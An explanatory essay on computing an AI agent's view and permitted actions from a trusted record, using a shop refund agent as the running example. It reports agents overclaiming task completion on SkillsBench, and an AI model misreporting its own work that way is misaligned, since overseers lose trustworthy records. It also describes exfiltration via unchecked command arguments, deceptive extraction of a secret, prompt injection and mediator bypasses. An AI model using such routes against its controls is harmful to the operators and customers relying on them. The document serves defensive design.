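# Computing what an AI agent may see and do from trusted state

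## What it means to compute an agent's environment from trusted state

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads some text, chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out, such as searching an inbox, running a command, looking up an order, or refunding a payment. The results return as observations. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on making such agents choose safer actions, writes the exchange as a history h_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_t) of observations and actions, from which the model proposes the next action a_t. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the facts it receives in observations, and it can affect the world only through tool calls.

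Whoever builds these two channels therefore decides what kind of environment the agent works in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, uses a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), as its unit of study. M is the model, and H is the harness, the software that assembles prompts and handles tool calls. E is the environment, which supplies the observable state and the admissible actions, and U is the person or institution that delegates the work. One of the review's examples is SWE-agent, a coding agent with commands and feedback designed for a language model. SWE-agent's designers showed that changing the interface could change performance without changing the model.

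Few systems use the interface to restrict an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) is a survey that applies classical computer security to agents. It notes that an agent "typically has uniform access to all tool calls", whether or not the current task needs them. One reason is that an agent's task comes from a user's typed request, whereas a phone app's developer knows what the app does and can declare its permissions in advance. Vendors mostly leave it to users to restrict the agent's access. For example, the survey cites OpenAI documentation that advises people to enable only the connectors the current task needs.

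The survey also describes eleven real attacks and finds that in six of them the agent had more privilege than its job required. In one, a coding agent asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains. A network diagnostic command was missing from the approval list, so secrets could leave the machine through its arguments. The flaw was that the agent had permission to run this command at any time and with any argument. Christodorescu and colleagues propose limiting the arguments to domains the user has approved.

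A more general fix is to have a trusted program use a protected record of the current state to compute what the agent may see and what it may do, and recompute both whenever the record changes.

### The definition

Let s be the trusted state: the protected record that the system treats as the truth and that the agent cannot write to directly. For each agent i, a fixed rule computes two things from s. The view, O_i(s), is the part of the record, filtered or rewritten, that the program shows to agent i. The action set, A_i(s), holds the actions, with their permitted arguments, that agent i may attempt. Together they form the derived environment:

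E_i(s) = (O_i(s), A_i(s))

This function does not take the model's own text as input. Instructions in a customer's email may change what the model proposes, but they don't change E_i(s) unless some path lets the email alter s. The environment also depends on the agent i, so two agents working from the same record at the same moment can have quite different environments. An action includes its arguments, so A_i(s) can contain "refund order O1" but not "refund" alone.

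The definition requires the task itself to be in the record. A rule can narrow the view to one customer's orders only if s contains the fact that agent i is working on that customer's ticket. A support desk already records such facts, but many other uses of agents have no such record. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right permissions would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. This information is only in the user's sentence, so some program has to infer the permissions from it. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change again, when the agent's context already holds untrusted text from the page. The survey lists such secure inference as an open research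 problem. Derived environments thus suit work that already arrives as records (tickets, claims, orders) better than they suit free-form requests.

### A support agent that can issue refunds

Take a shop that holds 10,000 orders. A customer, C7, has opened a support ticket, and the shop has assigned an agent to it. C7 has three orders:

| Order | Status | Price | Refundable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
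| O1 | delivered | $40 | yes |
| O2 | in transit | $120 | no |
| O3 | already refunded | $25 | no |

The shop's software offers four types of action: read an order, refund an order, message the customer and close the ticket. Only delivered, unrefunded orders can be refunded. All refunds come out of one pool that every support agent shares, and the pool has $60 left. The trusted state has a version number, now 17, that goes up by one with each change.

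The rule uses this record to compute a view that contains C7's three orders and none of the other 9,997. The action set contains six actions: read O1, read O2, read O3, refund O1, message C7, and close the ticket. The rule excludes refunding O2 because of its delivery status, and would also exclude it on price, since $120 exceeds the amount in the pool. The agent can therefore attempt only one refund, while an agent with the same four tools and no limit on their arguments could attempt 10,000.

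"Read O1" is an action whose result is an observation, so whatever a permitted read returns has to lie within the view. If the rules for actions and for the view are inconsistent, an agent can use a tool call to fetch what the view left out.

### One turn of the cycle

At version 17, the trusted program derives the view and the action set. The agent observes both, along with C7's message that the item in O1 arrived broken. The model proposes to refund O1, but no money has moved yet. A check happens at what *PROVISO* calls the commitment point, the moment after the model has proposed an action and before the software runs it.

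The proposal goes to the mediator, a trusted program that every attempted action must pass through before it takes effect. The mediator confirms that "refund O1" is in A_i(s) for the current state. It also confirms that the result would respect the shop's invariants, which are statements about the trusted state that must remain true after every change. One invariant is that the pool never falls below zero, and the $40 refund would reduce it from $60 to $20. The mediator accepts the proposal and the action commits, so O1 becomes a refunded order, the pool drops to $20 and the version moves to 18. The program then derives the environment again. The new view shows O1 as refunded, and the new action set contains five actions, none of them a refund. If the model had instead proposed to refund O3, perhaps because C7 insisted that the earlier money never arrived, the mediator would have refused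 and the state would have stayed at version 17.

The trusted software has to check each proposed action, even though it computed the set of allowed actions a moment earlier, because other agents can change the state while a model is preparing its answer. Suppose a second agent refunds $30 to another customer while the first is still composing its proposal. The pool is now down to $30, and the first agent's action set is out of date. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) therefore requires the system to evaluate the check and commit the change against the same version of the state, or to repeat the check if the version has changed.

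The mediator also needs more of the record than any single agent does. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, shows why with an example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. One agent may spend $45,000 or nothing, the other $60,000 or nothing, and each sees only its own part of the state. Either payment alone is within budget, but together they total $105,000, and neither agent can detect the overspend. In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, the agents send proposals to a "meta-agent" that sees the whole state, tests each proposal against the invariants, commits the acceptable ones and sends every agent an updated piece of the new state. Despite its name, the meta-agent decides by applying a fixed checklist of invariants, without using a language model for that step.

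Other recent designs divide the work in the same way. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) introduces SpecHarness, a system in which none of an agent's actions, outputs or assessments of its own work can directly establish what counts as true. For the shop, this means that only the commit changes the record, and a message from the agent saying it has refunded O1 does not.

It is as important to derive permissions again after each commit as it is to derive balances again. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) describes two agents that contribute to one configuration file. The finished file can pass every functional test even though one contribution came from a writer whose permission had been revoked by then. The tests miss this because they check only how the file works, and finding the problem requires comparing the file with current permissions.

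### Three weaker arrangements

Instead of computing an agent's environment from trusted state, developers most often write rules into the agent's instructions, such as "refund only delivered orders" and "do not discuss other customers." These rules work much of the time, but Christodorescu and colleagues object that they give only a statistical guarantee. A model trained or told never to do X still does it with some probability that depends on the input, and an attacker can choose the input. If a guard correctly refuses 99% of the time, a patient attacker can search for inputs that fall in the other 1%.

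*Situating AI Agents in their World* (Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa, 2025) compares asking an agent to keep a secret with not giving it the secret. The researchers wrote a fictional government document about a pandemic, with different facts meant for five audiences. In their own system, each group of agents received a version prepared for its audience. The comparison system used the standard configuration of AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, in which all the agents share a group chat and any separation of knowledge depends on prompts. The researchers then used deceptive requests to try to extract the document's confidential mortality rate from the agent that served the general public, and repeated their experiments 30 times. The AutoGen system leaked the rate up to 83% of the time, and theirs never did. This was a small prototype with one document and one secret, run on GPT-4o,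 which is now an old model, and another language model judged whether a leak had occurred. The 83% is therefore not a reliable estimate for current systems. The zero is more likely to hold, as long as the preparation step removes the secret, because an agent can only guess at a number it never received.

A second arrangement gives the agent the full list of tools and relies on the software behind them to refuse improper calls. This can be just as safe for the refund, since the software makes the same kind of check as a mediator, but it has other drawbacks. *ToolMenuBench* (2026), a benchmark for ways of shortening tool lists, uses the full list as its baseline and notes that it maximises prompt length, cost, exposure to risky tools and ambiguity in choosing a tool. One alternative in the benchmark shows a tool only if the current state satisfies the tool's preconditions, that is, when R_i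 ⊆ s_t, where R_i is the set of state variables that tool i requires and s_t is the state at step t. The paper adds that a callable tool may still be irrelevant or premature. For example, the agent is permitted to close C7's ticket at version 17 before answering the complaint, but doing so would be a mistake.

Refusing calls also doesn't limit what the agent sees. An agent that can't refund a stranger's order may still have the stranger's address in its context. The reverse error is to shorten the tool list without also checking each call. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for agents that acquire new tools as they work, treats a tool's visibility as separate from the authority to use it. A tool's description guides the model's choice, but hiding the description doesn't revoke the agent's authority to call the tool.

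The last of the three is a sandbox set up without regard to the task. A sandbox restricts what a running program can touch, using the operating system, a virtual machine or network rules. Suppose the shop's sandbox allows the agent's program to connect to the refund service and blocks every other address. Requests to refund O1 and O3 use the same connection to the same service, so the sandbox can't allow one and block the other. In *AgentKernel*, a proposal for an operating system built around agents, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit for restrictions on system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. A malicious instruction inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and violates no system-call policy. Browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write security rules at that level. They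 point to ceLLMate, a sandbox that enforces its rules on the web requests that clicks produce, since a web request shows what the click was for. Sandboxes are still needed, because an agent that can run arbitrary code may find a way around the mediator, and then the computed action set no longer describes what the agent can do.

A derived environment depends on the record being correct. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) examined what happens when software shows an agent the state of its task, issues directives based on that state, or enforces the state by blocking actions, all on synthetic project work. Displayed state helped to the extent that the model heeded it, and directives helped to the extent that the model obeyed them. Enforcement worked to the extent that the state, and the code that matched actions against it, were correct. It helped where failures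 were frequent and the state could settle the question, made no difference where failures were rare, and could do harm where the right action depended on a judgement that could not be made from the state. In the shop, the record can settle whether O1 has been delivered. But if a courier forgot to scan O2, a customer who has the parcel cannot get a refund, because the mediator will reject the agent's correct proposal every time.

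### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an agent's view comes from decision theory. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting under incomplete information, the agent cannot see the true state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on that state, and it must act on its history or on a belief formed from that history. *Engagement Process* (2026) restates this for agents with tools, writing the agent's information at time t as w_t = φ(h_t, t), a summary of everything it has done and observed. When there are several agents, each has its own view. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) gives every worker "a private, partial view of the state", often little more than its assigned tasks and its messages.

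Here a designer imposes partial observability on purpose, whereas decision theorists usually treat it as an unwanted result of poor sensors or a large world. As in decision theory, the agent acts on a long history. O_i(s) determines only what the program shows now, so after the program derives the environment for version 18, the agent's context still contains what it read at version 17.

The notation is older than language-model agents. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 1999 paper on the logic of distributed systems, writes O_i(s) for agent i's observation in state s. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) combines observation functions with the set of actions "enabled" for each agent in each state. In that logic, the agent's own strategy determines which actions are enabled, whereas here a trusted program determines A_i(s) and the agent's strategy only chooses from it.

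The mediator descends from the reference monitor, an idea that goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel behind the report worried that a malicious user could write programs to subvert the operating system's controls. The panel held that designers had to build in protection against such a user from the start, because nobody could add it to a finished system. A reference monitor stands between every active party (a person or a program) and every object that holds information. It must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify that it is correct. A language model fails the last condition because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, nobody can prove that a model will always enforce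 a policy correctly. That is a strong reason to keep the model out of the mediator, however good its judgement is on average.

The case for keeping an agent's view and action set small comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sets out eight design principles, and the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces the two that bear most directly on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The paper's glossary defines a "domain" as "the set of objects that currently may be directly accessed by a principal", where a principal is the party that holds the authorizations. This is close to the derived environment, and the word "currently" means that the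 set can change over time. The glossary also defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves the right to use it. Capabilities are one way to give an agent the members of its action set.

Least privilege usually concerns access to resources. Sterling extends it under the name "agent confinement", after Butler Lampson's confinement problem, which concerns borrowed programs that might leak the data they work with. A confined agent receives only the state its work needs and cannot change any of the state directly.

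### A pattern without a settled name

Sterling refers to "slices" of the global state, and Bentley and colleagues refer to "aspects" of a shared environment. Zhang uses "model projection" for the list of actions shown to the model at a given time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also uses "projection", meaning a view over fields already in the runtime state. The projection metaphor dates back at least to *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), in which an agent deals with a functional environment "projected from the material environment".

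These terms do not all refer to the same thing. Sterling's slice is the agent's view, and the meta-agent holds the rules about permitted changes. Zhang's projection covers the visible actions but grants no authority over resources, so a new skill can lengthen the list without changing the agent's rights. The aspects of Bentley and colleagues come closest to a complete environment, because agents both perceive and request changes through them, and the system regenerates every aspect after the shared document changes. But a language model writes each aspect, following a prompt that contains the policy for that audience. The model could include a forbidden fact by mistake, and the agent that received it would have no way to tell.

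## Choosing the trusted state and deciding who may change it

A rule can use only facts in the trusted state, so a designer can decide what to include there by writing each rule and listing the facts it reads. Before allowing a refund of O1, the shop's rule reads the order's status and price, the customer on the ticket, the agent's assignment to that ticket and the balance of the pool.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list for business decisions such as insurance payouts. Its controller stores every input to a decision, with its value and version. Besides the facts of the case, the inputs include thresholds, rules about who has authority, earlier decisions, deadlines and the dates on which policies take effect. Designers can easily forget these because they look like configuration. But if next month the shop starts refunding orders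 in transit, nobody will be able to tell whether an older refund was proper unless the record shows which rule applied at the time.

For the shop, the trusted state might look like this:

| Kind of record | Example | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Business records | O1 is delivered and cost $40 | the courier's feed and the checkout system |
| Identities | the ticket belongs to C7 | the login system |
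| Grants | this agent works on C7's ticket | the ticket queue |
| Budgets | the pool has $60 left | finance adds money, and committed refunds subtract it |
| Approvals | consent to an unusual refund | a manager whose authority covers the amount |
| Rules | only delivered, unrefunded orders qualify | staff, through a reviewed release |

The agent does not appear in the last column, because the mediator writes any refund that the agent proposes.

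Grants and approvals need particular care because someone can have access to a tool without the authority to make a decision with it. Bhadane and colleagues describe an application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million. A junior underwriter approves it in the software, which allows this even though the firm's rules reserve decisions of that size for senior staff. The researchers' design therefore stores each approval with the person's name, the authority they claimed, the version of the policy and a fingerprint, or hash, of the information behind the decision. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes, so the system can later check whether an approval still matches the facts.

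### Claims, memory and tool output

Agents produce a lot of text that reads like fact, such as "I have refunded O1" or "the courier confirms delivery." SpecHarness, the system from *Who Holds the Pen?*, keeps all such text outside its trusted boundary, including the agent's reports on its own work and the text that its tools return. The agent's prompts, memory and proposed arguments are also outside. The boundary encloses the ledger of committed results, the authorization service, the programs that check results and the audited wrappers around tools.

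An agent's reports on its own work can be unreliable. SpecHarness ran seven models on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools and produce files, and compared the agents' claims of completion with the results of the benchmark's own tests. Claims exceeded passes by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the seven, passed 71.3% of the tasks and claimed to have completed all of them. The paper states that every valid run ended in a claim of completion, in which case the gap should equal the failure rate. The reported figures fit this for three models but leave 7% to 14% of runs unexplained for the other four. Even so, a system that relied on these claims would have recorded many unfinished tasks as finished.

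Memory is a problem because it holds text the agent wrote earlier, perhaps while reading an email from C7, so a customer's false statement can return weeks later with no sign of its source. A tool's reply can also contain text from strangers, as when an agent opens a web page.

A true fact can still enter the trusted state by another route. If C7 writes that O2 has arrived, a trusted program can query the courier's system and record the answer. The shop then relies on the courier, and the customer's message only prompts the query.

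Bhadane and colleagues keep an agent's claims in the log but give every entry a type. In their insurance example, a parser (a program that extracts data from documents) finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines. The agent then summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. The log stores the three exceptions as facts and the summary as an assertion, and an assertion can never change a fact. If the summary had replaced the exceptions, the controller would have had nothing to compare it with, a failure that Bhadane and colleagues call "narrative capture." An entry's type records where the entry came from but doesn't guarantee that it is true. If the parser misreads a document, the log stores the mistake as a fact attributed to the parser.

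### A log that can rebuild the state

Many designs store the trusted state as an append-only log, to which a program can add entries but from which it can't remove or edit any. The current state is whatever results from applying the logged changes in order:

s_n = apply(s_{n−1}, e_n)

Here s_0 is the starting state, e_n is the nth change and "apply" is a fixed function. Applying the first seventeen changes to s_0 gives the shop's state at version 17, and the refund of O1 becomes the eighteenth change. To correct a mistake, someone adds a new entry that reverses the old one, so both stay in the log. An investigator can stop the replay at any point to see what the record contained when an agent acted.

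Replay works only if "apply" always gives the same result for the same input. Bhadane and colleagues therefore rebuild a case without calling a model or looking anything up outside the log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design that derives an agent's entire working state from its log and caches model and tool responses so that a replay makes no new calls. An auditor who only wants to know why a state became official needs less. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that it is enough to keep the input state, the external interactions, the check and the resulting state, because nobody has to reproduce the model's run. For O1, the shop has to show that the agent proposed the refund at version 17 and that the proposal passed the checks, but not why the model proposed it.

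The order of entries matters too, because the agents draw on the same pool. In the agent runtime of *L3M* (2026), only one process, the sequencer, writes to the log. Users, models and tools post signals to its queue, and it appends those that are consistent with the log. *Springdrift* (2026), another runtime, rebuilds its working tables at startup by replaying append-only files, up to 30 days of them by default. The tables make lookups fast, but the files remain the authority. An investigator can trace any fact in the files to the cycle in which the agent created it.

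These runtimes log the model's output along with everything else. An append-only log therefore proves that the model produced a sentence at a certain time, but not that the sentence is true. The shop must compute its trusted state only from entries that passed a check.

### Agentic Redux, step by step

Agentic Redux is the most fully specified of these designs. It uses a meta-agent to stop two agents from jointly overspending a budget. Sterling modelled it on Redux, a web-page library in which the visible components only display data and a central function makes every change.

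A human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field. A language model then derives agent roles from it. For each process, the model lists everything the process reads or writes, which Sterling calls its state footprint. The model groups processes whose footprints overlap substantially and creates a role for each group. The role's footprint is the union of the footprints in the group, and it determines what state the agent receives. In the shop, issuing a refund uses the order's status and price and the pool, while sending a message uses the customer's contact details. If the designer puts both processes into one role, the agent that writes to customers also sees the pool's balance.

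Sterling's procedure ends with a check that no role touches state its processes don't need. In the formal version this check cannot fail, because a role's footprint is defined as the union of its processes' footprints. Even a single role that does everything would pass. Sterling acknowledges that small roles are good practice but that the logic does not require them. How much each agent sees therefore depends on whoever reviews how processes are grouped into roles.

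The language model also derives the invariants from the ontology's policy rules and from its preconditions of the form "this process cannot occur unless that holds." Some invariants concern only one role's data, and Sterling's main text suggests that the worker in that role could enforce them. But in the formal version, the meta-agent checks every invariant itself, which is safer because the worker may be a language model.

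Once the system is running, it repeats the following cycle:

1. The kernel, the trusted core of the program, selects a role and computes its slice from the current state.
2. The agent in that role reads the slice, calls a model or tools if it needs to, and returns a proposed action.
3. The meta-agent works out the candidate state, meaning the state that would result from the action.
4. It tests the candidate against the invariants in a fixed order. Each test returns "pass", "reject" or "escalate", and the meta-agent stops at the first result other than a pass.
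5. If every invariant passes, the candidate becomes the new state. Otherwise the state stays as it was, and an escalated proposal also joins a queue for a human.
6. The meta-agent adds one entry to the log with the time, the action and the outcome. If it did not approve the action, the entry also names the failed invariant and gives the reason.

The refund of O1 passes every test. A refund of O2 would leave the pool at −$60, so the meta-agent would reject it and log the pool invariant as the reason. Since the function in step 3 is deterministic, anyone with the starting state and the approved entries can rebuild the current state.

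### What the two theorems guarantee

Sterling proves two main theorems about this cycle in a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language for reasoning about programs. According to the invariant-preservation theorem, if the starting state satisfies every invariant, so does every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose and in whatever order they act. The proof is by induction. Only an approval changes the state, and the meta-agent approves a candidate only after it passes every invariant.

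By the audit-log theorem, each decision adds exactly one entry, which correctly records the action, time and outcome, and the failed invariant if there was one. No other step adds entries, and existing entries never change.

A language model generated about 90% of the appendix that contains the proofs. Sterling caught errors in earlier versions and judges the published proofs sound. The use of a language model is less of a concern because the induction is short enough for a reader to check by hand. The gap between the formal model and the software is a larger concern, because a bug in the real program can break either guarantee. Sterling therefore recommends a separate monitoring layer.

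The threat model allows agents to propose anything, whether through hallucination, a faulty tool, a deliberate attack or a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to redirect a model. It also allows for bugs in domain-specific code, but the meta-agent can catch a bug only if the result violates an invariant. Suppose a bug makes the refund of O1 subtract $4 from the pool instead of $40. The candidate has $56 in the pool, which is above zero, so the meta-agent approves it. To catch this, the shop would need another invariant, such as a rule that the pool plus all refunds must equal the money finance put in.

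The threat model excludes several problems. If an invariant misstates the real policy, the meta-agent will enforce it anyway. Sterling relies on the surrounding software to record outside events faithfully, and leaves the question of whether useful work eventually gets done to a later paper.

The confidentiality of the log is also out of scope, although the log combines all the data that the slices separate. The shop's log would cover every customer's refunds, including proposals that the meta-agent refused, so an agent that could search it could read what its view hides. Springdrift gives its agent tools for inspecting the log of its own earlier cycles, which helps with debugging. A shop that gave its agent similar tools would have to filter the log by the same rule as the orders.

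Sterling also describes a version with a human supervisor. When a proposal escalates, all other activity stops until the supervisor decides, and the supervisor may commit a state that breaks the invariants. The invariants are then preserved only if every supervisor commit respects them. The log entry identifies the supervisor and lists the result of each invariant, so an auditor can find the overrides mechanically. An override can also make later, unrelated candidates fail. If a supervisor approves the $120 refund of O2 and leaves the pool at −$60, every later candidate will fail the pool invariant, including one that only records a message to C7, until a change brings the pool back to zero or above.

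### What the two domains demonstrate

Sterling provides working code for two domains. One is billing for urine drug tests under AHCCCS, an Arizona health-coverage program. The number of tests the program pays for depends on how long the patient has gone without a positive result. Patients past 90 days can have three definitive tests, which identify specific drugs, in a 90-day period, while those in their first 30 days can have one every seven days.

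Sterling follows a patient called David, who is past 90 days and had a negative definitive test on March 23. On March 26, a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and his clinic orders a definitive test to confirm the result. A billing agent that still has David in the 90-day group counts two tests in 90 days and expects payment. But the positive screen has put him back in the first group, so the program won't pay for a second definitive test within a week. The lab, billing and clinical agents each have part of this information, and the meta-agent has all of it.

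The other domain is disclosing security vulnerabilities to the organisations whose software contains them. Four agents handle reports, patches, cryptographic commitments and publication, under nine invariants. One invariant caps the number of reports a maintainer can receive within a set period.

The code shows that one kernel can run two unrelated sets of rules, and that the derivation procedure produces plausible roles for both. Sterling gives no error rates, comparison with another design or results from live use. Sterling also chose the two domains for their similar structure, which makes them a favourable sample. In both, specialists with partial information propose actions to a decider who has all of it. Sterling suggests that the simple meta-agent could speed up disclosure as well, but has not measured this.

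### SpecHarness asks for evidence

Agentic Redux tests whether a change leads to a permitted state, but not whether the change is accurate. In the disclosure domain, a patch-tracking agent reads release notes and other public signals and proposes updates to the record of each patch. Other invariants use that record to determine whether publication is allowed. If the agent mistakes a partial fix for a complete one, its update may still satisfy every invariant, in which case the meta-agent will commit it.

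SpecHarness closes this gap for requirements that a program can check. An entry in its ledger can change only through a commit that names an obligation (a requirement from the task's instructions) and supplies a definite pass or fail from the checking program assigned to that obligation. If the checker crashes, the ledger doesn't change. A pass expires when a file or input it was based on changes. In a test with 248 such changes, each made after a pass, the outdated evidence always remained usable with expiry switched off and never did with it switched on.

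A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also helped write these rules by turning the instructions into obligations, which the designers froze before the agents ran. In a trial on separate tasks, it found 77 of the 81 requirements that the designers had marked. Requirements that no program can reliably check remain advice to the agent. The designers also tested 278 candidate checkers on cases with known answers and let 250 of them block an agent's work.

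Across the seven models, the average pass rate on SkillsBench rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share of runs that the system accepted although they failed the official tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. Part of this improvement comes from the feedback that agents received and the repairs they then made, and the agents used about 1.5 times as many tokens. An ablation with GPT-5.6 Sol gives a better idea of the commit rule's contribution. When the designers removed the rule, wrongly accepted runs rose from 6.9% to 25.3%, while the pass rate fell only from 85.1% to 81.6%. The rule therefore seems to improve the accuracy of the record more than the quality of the work, although the designers caution that the runs were not matched in other respects. Even with the full system, about one run in eight across the seven models was wrongly accepted, so a commit backed by evidence can still be wrong.

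A shop could use both ideas by requiring evidence from the courier before O2 becomes "delivered" and checking the pool before any refund commits.

### How the record goes wrong

Suppose the import from the checkout system records O1's price as $60 when C7 paid $40. The agent proposes the refund, the pool can just cover it, and C7 receives $20 too much even though every check passed. Replaying the log would not reveal the error, because the same entry produces the same wrong price. The replay procedure in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) has the same limit, because it tests whether the records are consistent with each other, and a false record can be consistent with the rest. Comparing the shop's refunds with an independent source, such as the card company's statement, would expose the wrong price. The shop could then use the entry's source label to find the faulty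 import, other orders with wrong prices, and any refunds that relied on them.

An invariant can also fail to express the real rule. Suppose the shop uses Agentic Redux and its only invariant is that the pool never falls below zero. An agent proposes to refund O3 a second time. In the candidate state, O3 is still marked as refunded, the pool has gone from $60 to $35, and the invariant passes. The mediator described earlier would refuse because "refund O3" is not in the action set, but Agentic Redux has no such separate check. Its invariants take only the candidate state as input, so they can't refer to the action or the previous state. To express the rule, the designer has to add a field for the total refunded on each order and require that it never exceed the price. O3's total would then be $50 against a price of $25, and the meta-agent would reject the proposal.

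Sterling's method for finding such omissions is to follow an item through its life cycle and check, at each transition, whether the invariants block everything they should. This would expose the second refund of O3, but it is less suited to finding rules that are too strict. Sterling's list for vulnerability disclosure seems to contain such a rule. The embargo rule forbids publication until a patch is out and the embargo has ended, unless the flaw is already public. The patch rule makes an exception for flaws whose embargo has ended without a patch. As worded, the embargo rule cancels that exception, so a vendor could prevent publication forever by never releasing a patch. The code may resolve the conflict, since users can configure the embargo terms. Neither theorem would reveal the conflict, because a system that never publishes anything breaks no invariant.

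A rule like this would produce a long run of refusals in the log, all citing the same invariant. Test cases can reveal it sooner if they include actions that ought to succeed. Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 cases for their controller, 27 with a failure and 15 without. In one of the 15, an amount changed but stayed within the approver's limit, and the controller still required a new decision. They would have missed this if they had tested only failures. But they wrote both the rules and the cases, so any misunderstanding of the real policy would probably appear in both.

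The remaining danger is a second way to change the store. If an administrator edits the database directly and raises the pool from $60 to $160, every later check will use the wrong balance. Replaying the log does reveal this change, because the log still gives $60. *SenWorld* (2026), a simulator that generates test data, logs each event before acting on it and archives full snapshots of the state, so an auditor can compare the two. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* protects the log itself by linking each record to the previous one with a hash, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recompute the chain, so the shop should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

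None of these comparisons would reveal a payment that bypasses both the database and the log, such as a refund that a forgotten script sends straight to the card company. Bhadane and colleagues exclude such bypasses from their guarantee, because a controller can't stop an action that never reaches it. They make bypasses less likely by giving the credentials for consequential actions only to a connector that must first get the controller's permission. SpecHarness searched for bypasses with 1,628 tests and found 11, four of them through subprocesses (programs started by another program). It withdrew its claim of prevention for the affected paths. The shop would discover the script's refund when it checked the card company's statement against the log and found a payment with no matching entry.

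## Computing what the agent may see

Once the shop has a record it can trust, a program can compute each agent's view, O_i(s), from it. Most views need only four operations. The program can keep some rows and leave out the rest, drop fields from the rows it keeps, replace a value with a handle (a meaningless label that trusted software can later turn back into the value), and summarise many details in one short statement.

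Suppose the shop's record of an order has six fields: number, customer, status, price, delivery address and the card that paid for it. To build the view for C7's ticket, the program looks up the agent's ticket, finds the customer who opened it, keeps that customer's orders and copies three fields from each:

O_i(s) = {(number(o), status(o), price(o)) : o ∈ orders(s) and customer(o) = customer(ticket(i))}

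Choosing rows cuts 10,000 orders to three, and dropping fields removes the card numbers and addresses. This leaves the number, status and price of O1, O2 and O3. Agentic Redux computes its slices in a similar way, using a role's processes to determine what to keep.

The agent doesn't need the card number because "refund O1" names only the order, and the payment software looks up the card after the mediator has accepted the action. When an agent has to tell apart values that it should not read, the view can replace them with labels, called handles. If C7 paid for O1 and O2 with different cards and asks which card will receive the refund, the view can call them card A and card B. The shop should assign these labels at random or in sequence rather than by hashing the card number, because card numbers are short enough for a computer to try candidates until one matches the hash.

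The order of operations matters too. If the program selects C7's rows and then averages the prices, the result is $61.67, which describes three orders the agent can already see. If it averages first, the result contains information about the other 9,997 orders.

### The database precedent

A program can easily prepare a view in advance when the agent needs only three orders. It is harder when the agent can ask its own questions, because the program must then restrict every possible answer. Database researchers were working on this problem in the 1970s. In *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, Stonebraker and Wong (1974) described the access controls of INGRES, an early Berkeley system for storing data in tables. INGRES rewrites each query before running it. Byun (2004) explains in the seminar slides *Access Control by Query Modification* that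 the rewritten query cannot violate the access rules, so the rest of the system can process it without considering protection again.

In *Views, Authorization, and Locking in a Relational Data Base System* (1974), Chamberlin, Gray and Traiger of IBM proposed using the query language to build restricted tables, which they called views, and attaching permissions to their columns. "View" has nearly the same meaning here.

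Query modification survives in what database products call row-level security. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, and the database adds the condition to every query on that table. Byun describes how Oracle's Virtual Private Database does this. For the agent on C7's ticket, the change might look like this:

```
asked:  count orders where refunded_on = today
run:    count orders where refunded_on = today and customer = C7
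```

*Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) favours putting such rules in the database because developers otherwise write them into application code, which has many drawbacks. For example, a shop whose agents use a dozen tools to read orders would need the same filter in every tool, and a single omission could expose every order. But the database can apply the right filter only if it can identify the agent making the query. If every tool logs in under one shared account, the database can't pick out C7.

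### A false answer or a refusal

Suppose the shop has refunded 14 orders today, none of them C7's, and refunded O3 last week. The agent asks how many orders were refunded today. The rewritten query above returns zero, which protects the other customers but answers a different question from the one the agent asked. The agent might tell C7 that no refunds have gone out today, or conclude that the refund service is down. Byun gives a similar example, in which a query for the average salary silently becomes one for a single department's average.

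Rizvi and colleagues call this the Truman model, after the film about a man who doesn't know his world is a stage set. In their alternative, the non-Truman model, the database either runs a query unchanged or rejects it. The count of today's refunds depends on 9,997 orders outside the view, so the database rejects the query, and the agent at least knows that it doesn't have the count. *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model* applies the idea to XML documents and points out its advantage, which is that access control never changes what a query means.

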